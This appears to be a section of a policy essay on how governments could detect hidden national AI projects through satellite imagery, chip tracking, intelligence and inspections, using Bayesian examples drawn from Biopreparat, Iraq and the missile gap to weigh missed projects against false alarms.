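A perfect record over a few cases is weaker evidence of reliable detection than it may seem. A system with only a 37 percent chance of detecting each cheat would still catch three out of three 5 percent of the time. The record also omits any cheat whom nobody caught. Inspectors were not responsible for every detection, either. Inspections under the treaty that banned Russia's intermediate-range missile had ended in 2001, so the United States detected the missile with its own intelligence and made the violation public in 2014.

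Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts at declared plants make secret work harder to hide, because the state has to keep people, material and records from moving between that work and the plants. Part of the correlation may exist because a government with nothing to hide is both more willing to accept strict inspections and easier to judge correctly.

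Analysts also found formal promises useful, though not because they believed them. Bollfrass writes that they looked at which restrictions a government refused to accept, as a clue to the options it wanted to keep.

An agreement's good record can shape expectations just as failures do. In a 2022 article on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, Kaplow argues that states comply only as long as others do, and that they are often unsure whether others are complying. The agreement's track record gives them information about others' compliance. However, uneventful years of inspections don't lead to commissions of inquiry, and they are much harder to remember than failures like Iraq.

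## What each memory implies for detecting a hidden AI project

A government that remembers Biopreparat or Iraq still has to work out which signs of a hidden AI project would be visible from outside. Such a project needs chips, buildings, electricity and cooling, which leave physical traces, as well as ideas and researchers, which leave far fewer. Current estimates suggest that other states would probably notice a very large project but could easily miss a small one.

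### What satellites and sales records can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal AI data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A data center of this size needs cooling equipment that stands out, while smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. A campus with 300,000 chips would be about thirty times the detection threshold.

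The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence of where detection stops, and an intelligence agency with sharper images and more analysts might do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody was trying to hide the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end of that range would be difficult.

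Electricity records can also point to a data center if the local utility cooperates, but they can't show what the electricity is for. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

Sales records cover more chips but give less detail about each one. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centers that house about 3 million of them, or 15 percent. It looked only for the largest and most visible sites, so a wider search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips, more than three-quarters of the total, to the companies that own them.

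That left 4.5 million chips, of which Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would reduce the unexplained remainder to about a million. This is a rough and generous upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since a million chips in one place would be very hard to miss. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is or what it is computing.

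Algorithms are much harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers came up with around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

This doesn't mean a state could build a leading model with eight chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to advance the state of the art would have to test them at scale, which would make it easier to notice. For now, it would also need some of the few people with the right skills, and Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of them. Looking for these people will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect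 than people.

### An agreement that tracks 98.5 percent of chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much higher estimate in July 2026 as part of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. The group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario.

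The two sides would find most of the chips in giant data centers and trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each side would then move its chips into licensed data centers where the other could send auditors. They would also control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make.

Plan A's 98.5 percent and Epoch AI's 15 percent are compatible. Epoch AI's researchers used public sources, and nobody was required to help them. Plan A's figure assumes that both governments have signed an agreement, opened the records and admitted auditors, so it doesn't indicate what either government can see today.

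The share of chips that auditors track is also not their probability of detecting a secret project. If China put the untracked 1.5 percent into one such project, auditors could be watching nearly every chip and still have little chance of noticing it. By Epoch AI's count, 1.5 percent of the world's chips would be about 300,000.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) and gain a decisive advantage. The two countries in the scenario should get what they want from the agreement before then. That estimate depends heavily on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Alexander warns that once someone can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, agreements between states that distrust each other will stop working.

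*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, doubts that China would sign, because China leads in many other technologies and may not believe that trailing by several months in AI threatens it. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

The reviewer also objects that an alarm would be hard to interpret. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. A warning about AI would be less certain, more like experts who often disagree concluding that someone might have launched a missile. The objection is good when the dispute is about what a declared data center is doing. It is weaker for hidden data centers, because an agreement can make any large undeclared cluster a violation, whatever it is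 computing, and inspectors would then only have to establish that the chips were there.

### Putting the memories into the formulas

Nobody has measured how often an intelligence service would detect a hidden AI project or report one that doesn't exist, so the numbers here are illustrative. They start from the earlier example, with a 20 percent chance of a hidden project, a detection probability (d) of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5 percent. A government that remembers past failures might assume a lower d or a higher f.

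| What the government has in mind | Assumed rates | Chance of a hidden project after silence | Chance of a hidden project after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular failure | d = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 3% | 82% |
| Biopreparat | d = 0.5, f = 0.05 | 12% | 71% |
| Biopreparat, taken more seriously | d = 0.1, f = 0.05 | 19% | 33% |
| Iraq in 2002 | d = 0.9, f = 0.3 | 3% | 43% |
| Biopreparat and Iraq | d = 0.5, f = 0.3 | 15% | 29% |

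If the intelligence services would detect only a tenth of real projects, hearing nothing from them should barely reassure the government. Its estimate of the chance that a hidden project exists falls only from 20 percent to 19 percent. Remembering Iraq mainly makes the government trust reports of a project less.

A government can sensibly apply both lessons only up to a point. If it assumed a 10 percent detection probability and a 30 percent false-alarm rate, an alarm would lower the chance of a project from 20 percent to 8, because its services would raise alarms more often when there was no project than when there was one. Few services are that bad, and reports from one that was would be useful only if the government treated them as evidence of the opposite.

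A 50 percent chance of detecting a hidden AI project is easy to imagine. Suppose that half of all possible hidden projects are large and half are small, and that the services would notice 90 percent of the large ones and 10 percent of the small ones, or half overall. If they detected nothing, the chance of a hidden project would be 12 percent, and nine-tenths of that chance would come from small projects. The government's level of concern should then depend mostly on what a small project could do.

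The time allowed for detection also matters. An intelligence service with a 90 percent chance of noticing a project within a year has only about a 44 percent chance of noticing it within three months, if the chance is the same every month. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat after 16 years and could still act on it, but a warning that came a year after a rival trained a dangerous model might be useless.

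Remembering the missile gap would probably affect a third number, the probability a government assigns to a hidden project before any report arrives. An official who remembers that the Soviet Union was not racing to build missiles may suspect that China is not racing either. If that official starts at 10 percent instead of 20, an alarm from the original service raises the estimate to 67 percent instead of 82.

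The claim that remembering a failure changes these numbers is an inference. Good evidence shows that Iraq affected how officials treated later warnings about Syria, but it is only a reasonable guess that such memories will affect judgments about AI in the same way. It is also unclear how much they should. Alexander Bollfrass found that underestimates of nuclear programs have been far more common than overestimates, which gives some reason to worry more about missed projects than about false alarms.

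A state that held both memories would want additional evidence from another source. It would gain little by asking its services to demand more evidence before raising an alarm, because they would then miss more projects. In the last row of the table, an alarm leaves a 29 percent chance that the project is real. Suppose inspectors can then visit the suspected site, and that they would recognize a real project 90 percent of the time and mistake an innocent site for one 2 percent of the time. The chance that the project exists would rise to about 95 percent if they reported one and fall to about 4 percent if they did not.

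Inspectors can do less when there are no signs of a project, because they need a site to inspect. In that case, the state would want several detection methods that don't fail for the same reason. Three independent methods that each detect half of all projects would together detect 88 percent of them. But if all three relied on someone inside the project talking, secrecy as strict as Biopreparat's could defeat them together, and the combined detection rate might be close to 50 percent.

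### Missile silos, fermenters and data centers

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) asks which older technology AI resembles, drawing on a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A fixed missile force is easy to monitor from a distance because it needs large, stationary structures with no civilian purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and checking it requires access to the plant. The owner has good reasons to refuse that access, since the plant may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

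Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places AI between them.

| | Missile silo | Fermenter | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can satellites find it? | Yes | They can see the building, which looks like other industrial plants | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Does finding it show its purpose? | Yes | No | No |
| Does civilian industry use the same equipment? | No | Yes | Yes |
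| Can it become more dangerous without new construction? | To some extent, with extra warheads | Yes, if it grows something else | Yes, with better software |

A large training cluster needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and a supply chain that runs through a few companies. Those needs could make it detectable, like a missile silo, but the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. To find out whether one training run stayed below an agreed limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power for a crisis.

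Finding no hidden large data centers should be about as reassuring as finding no missile sites was after satellites had photographed the Soviet Union. Finding no smaller data centers or research should be about as unreassuring as finding no biological weapons was. A warning that a large data center exists should be convincing, since other people can look at the photographs, but a warning about what it is doing should be much less so.

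Neither older case prepares a government well for the last row of the table. The Soviet Union could not have turned four missiles into four hundred by improving their software. But a more efficient algorithm can let an AI developer get a more capable model from the same chips, perhaps without exceeding the agreed limit. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when answering, with no new training run to detect. DeepSeek's R1 showed that an estimate based mainly on hardware can miss a rival's progress.

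Daley therefore treats a limit on training compute as a useful warning sign that governments will need to revise, but doubts that it can serve as a lasting measure of capability. A state's intelligence services could correctly report that a rival has built nothing new and still miss a large change in what the rival can do.

### Imagined races

Arguments about AI have drawn on the missile gap. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two groups of well-meaning experts who joined crash programs because they believed a dictatorship was ahead. Scientists such as Leo Szilard pushed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash program. At RAND, Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent an attack by Soviet missiles that did not exist. Some skipped the retirement plan because they did not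 expect to live long enough to use it.

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, worries that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China. If they wrongly believed in an "AGI gap", they might support a sprint that brought dangerous AI sooner, even though no rival was racing them. His main advice is "make sure you're actually in a race". He suggests watching whether a rival's leading researchers stop publishing, where its computing power is, and how much its government spends.

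Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, objected that this judged the scientists with hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi nuclear monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the American program. He thought people should weigh how bad each outcome would be before deciding how skeptical to be. Another reader pointed out that Belfield drew his lessons from two overestimates and mentioned only in passing that Americans had expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came.

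Belfield accepted much of this. He replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and had not tried to establish which mistake was more common. He agreed that the early decisions were defensible. But he noted that neither program stopped when accurate information arrived, in 1944 for the bomb and in 1961 for the missiles. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter.

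In their later joint article, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl acknowledged that not all crash programs are mistaken and called for more intelligence on what other states can do and intend to do. They also cited AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily trying to copy something unreal. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles had a similar effect. How often a government raises a false alarm therefore depends partly on how much its rival wants to frighten it.

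Checking whether a race exists is good advice, but it helps only if a government can tell when there isn't one. Belfield lists the Soviet biological weapons program among his imagined races, because Soviet officials assumed the United States was secretly continuing its own. They had no easy way to check. Weak detection can therefore encourage an imagined race as well as hide a real program.

Others have since made the missile gap comparison. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned of a new "bomber-missile gap". In the CNAS podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2025), he also challenged talk of an AI arms race. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) applies the comparison to the argument that China would win if the United States paced its AI development, and contends that this argument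 is wrong about what Beijing can do.

All of these writers use the missile gap mainly to argue about how fast the United States should develop AI, and they focus on overestimates of a rival's known efforts. Their arguments don't show how a government would react to a report of a secret Chinese project, or to the lack of such a report. The documented links from Iraq and Biopreparat to AI are weaker still. Belfield mentions Iraq once, as a possible smaller example. Scher cites the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, but for how agencies find secret programs, not for their mistakes.

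### Sabotage on an uncertain alarm

A wrong report would matter most if states were ready to attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state would try to dominate the world through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or, if those failed, missiles.

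Jason Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the threat of sabotage works only if each side can see what the other is doing. He gives an example of an overestimate and an example of an underestimate. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. American sabotage could then lead China to retaliate. Or the analysts might miss an important new model design, and the United States might fail to act until China had an unbeatable lead.

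He gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centers are imperfect measures of progress because it may also come from better algorithms. A breakthrough may happen faster than analysts can confirm it. Development takes place in many laboratories at once, and spying to follow it looks much like spying to steal it. Either side may also decide to strike first because it fears the other is about to attack.

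Hendrycks and his colleagues anticipated part of this. They wanted states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable ones, partly to spare data centers that only serve consumers. They also suggested that AI tools might one day help with verification. Arnold replies that those tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

The illustrative numbers support Arnold's concern about both errors. A state that remembered Iraq would think an alarm had a 43 percent chance of being right. If it attacked after every alarm, it would hit an innocent target more often than a guilty one. If it attacked only when it thought a project probably existed, it would ignore the alarm, and a rival who knew this would have less to fear.

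The memory of Biopreparat could lead a state to attack even when its intelligence services report nothing, because it makes the state trust them less. Suppose a state thinks that letting a rival's project succeed would be twenty times as bad as attacking when there is no project, so it attacks whenever it puts the chance of a project above about 5 percent. Starting from an estimate of 20 percent, it would attack without any word from its services. If it trusts them to detect 90 percent of projects, hearing nothing from them lowers its estimate to 3 percent, and it holds back. If it thinks they would detect only half, hearing nothing lowers its estimate only to 12 percent, and it attacks. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make a sensible government more cautious, but it shows why a rival might want to be observed.

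Attackers may also care less about a data center's purpose than Hendrycks and his colleagues hoped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion during the 2026 conflict, Shanahan described an Iranian drone attack on an Amazon data center. He said one could easily argue that the center had both military and civilian uses, and he expected states to become less reluctant to hit such targets.

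### Intelligence and inspections in treaty proposals

Most proposals for an agreement on AI would combine inspections with some form of intelligence gathering. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven include inspectors at declared sites, and six include satellite surveillance. Only four would use human intelligence and interviews to look for hidden sites, and two would use signals or cyber intelligence. The proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

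That emphasis may be sensible for research, since Koopmanschap and Barten think progress on detection could be harder. But they also expect detection to be the first method to fail as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Tracking chips from the factory and monitoring declared data centers would still work at that point. A state that remembered Biopreparat would therefore want to trace existing chips before small clusters mattered. Once both sides had accounted for the old chips and were tracking the new ones, finding a hidden building would matter much less.

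*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three of the others are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like the chips' power use. The remaining two are whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. The technical layers still need a good deal of research, but states could start using the ones that rely on people fairly soon.

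Baker and colleagues see clear advantages in national intelligence, since states have long experience with it and may be able to use it without the rival's consent. But it is more adversarial, its effectiveness is unclear, and other countries have trouble checking it. This last problem arose over Iraq, when German officials would not let Americans question Curveball. The American public could not question him either. Other parties would find it easier to believe a report they can test, such as the location of an undeclared data center.

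Arms control treaties offer a partial solution. Scher notes that agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to use its national technical means and forbade the other to interfere with them. An AI agreement could protect satellites and other sensors in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. It lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. No state has ever used this right, so it is hard to say how well it would work against a determined cheat.

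These tools would help most together. Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to go, as the teams that visited Biopreparat did with Pasechnik's information. They can also test an alarm before anyone acts on it. The IAEA did this successfully for Iraq's aluminum tubes, although the United States invaded anyway. Scher's list of ways to find secret AI projects includes both intelligence and inspections, along with protection and rewards for whistleblowers. Offering asylum to an informant's whole family might have brought someone out of Biopreparat sooner, but that is speculation.

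More monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a spiral in which a state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see. The restrictions raise doubts about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which make the state more fearful. Better AI tools speed up the spiral because they help analysts deduce secrets from harmless-looking data as well as spot violations. Opponents could naturally cite Biopreparat, which shows that a large violation can stay hidden for years, though this example is an inference and not part of Daley's argument.

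Instruments cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each side's number came from a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not from seismic measurements. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

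Daley suggests that governments should test monitoring methods together before they start to bargain, measuring what each method can detect and what secrets it would expose. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. The group worked for two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would have to produce results in much shorter cycles.
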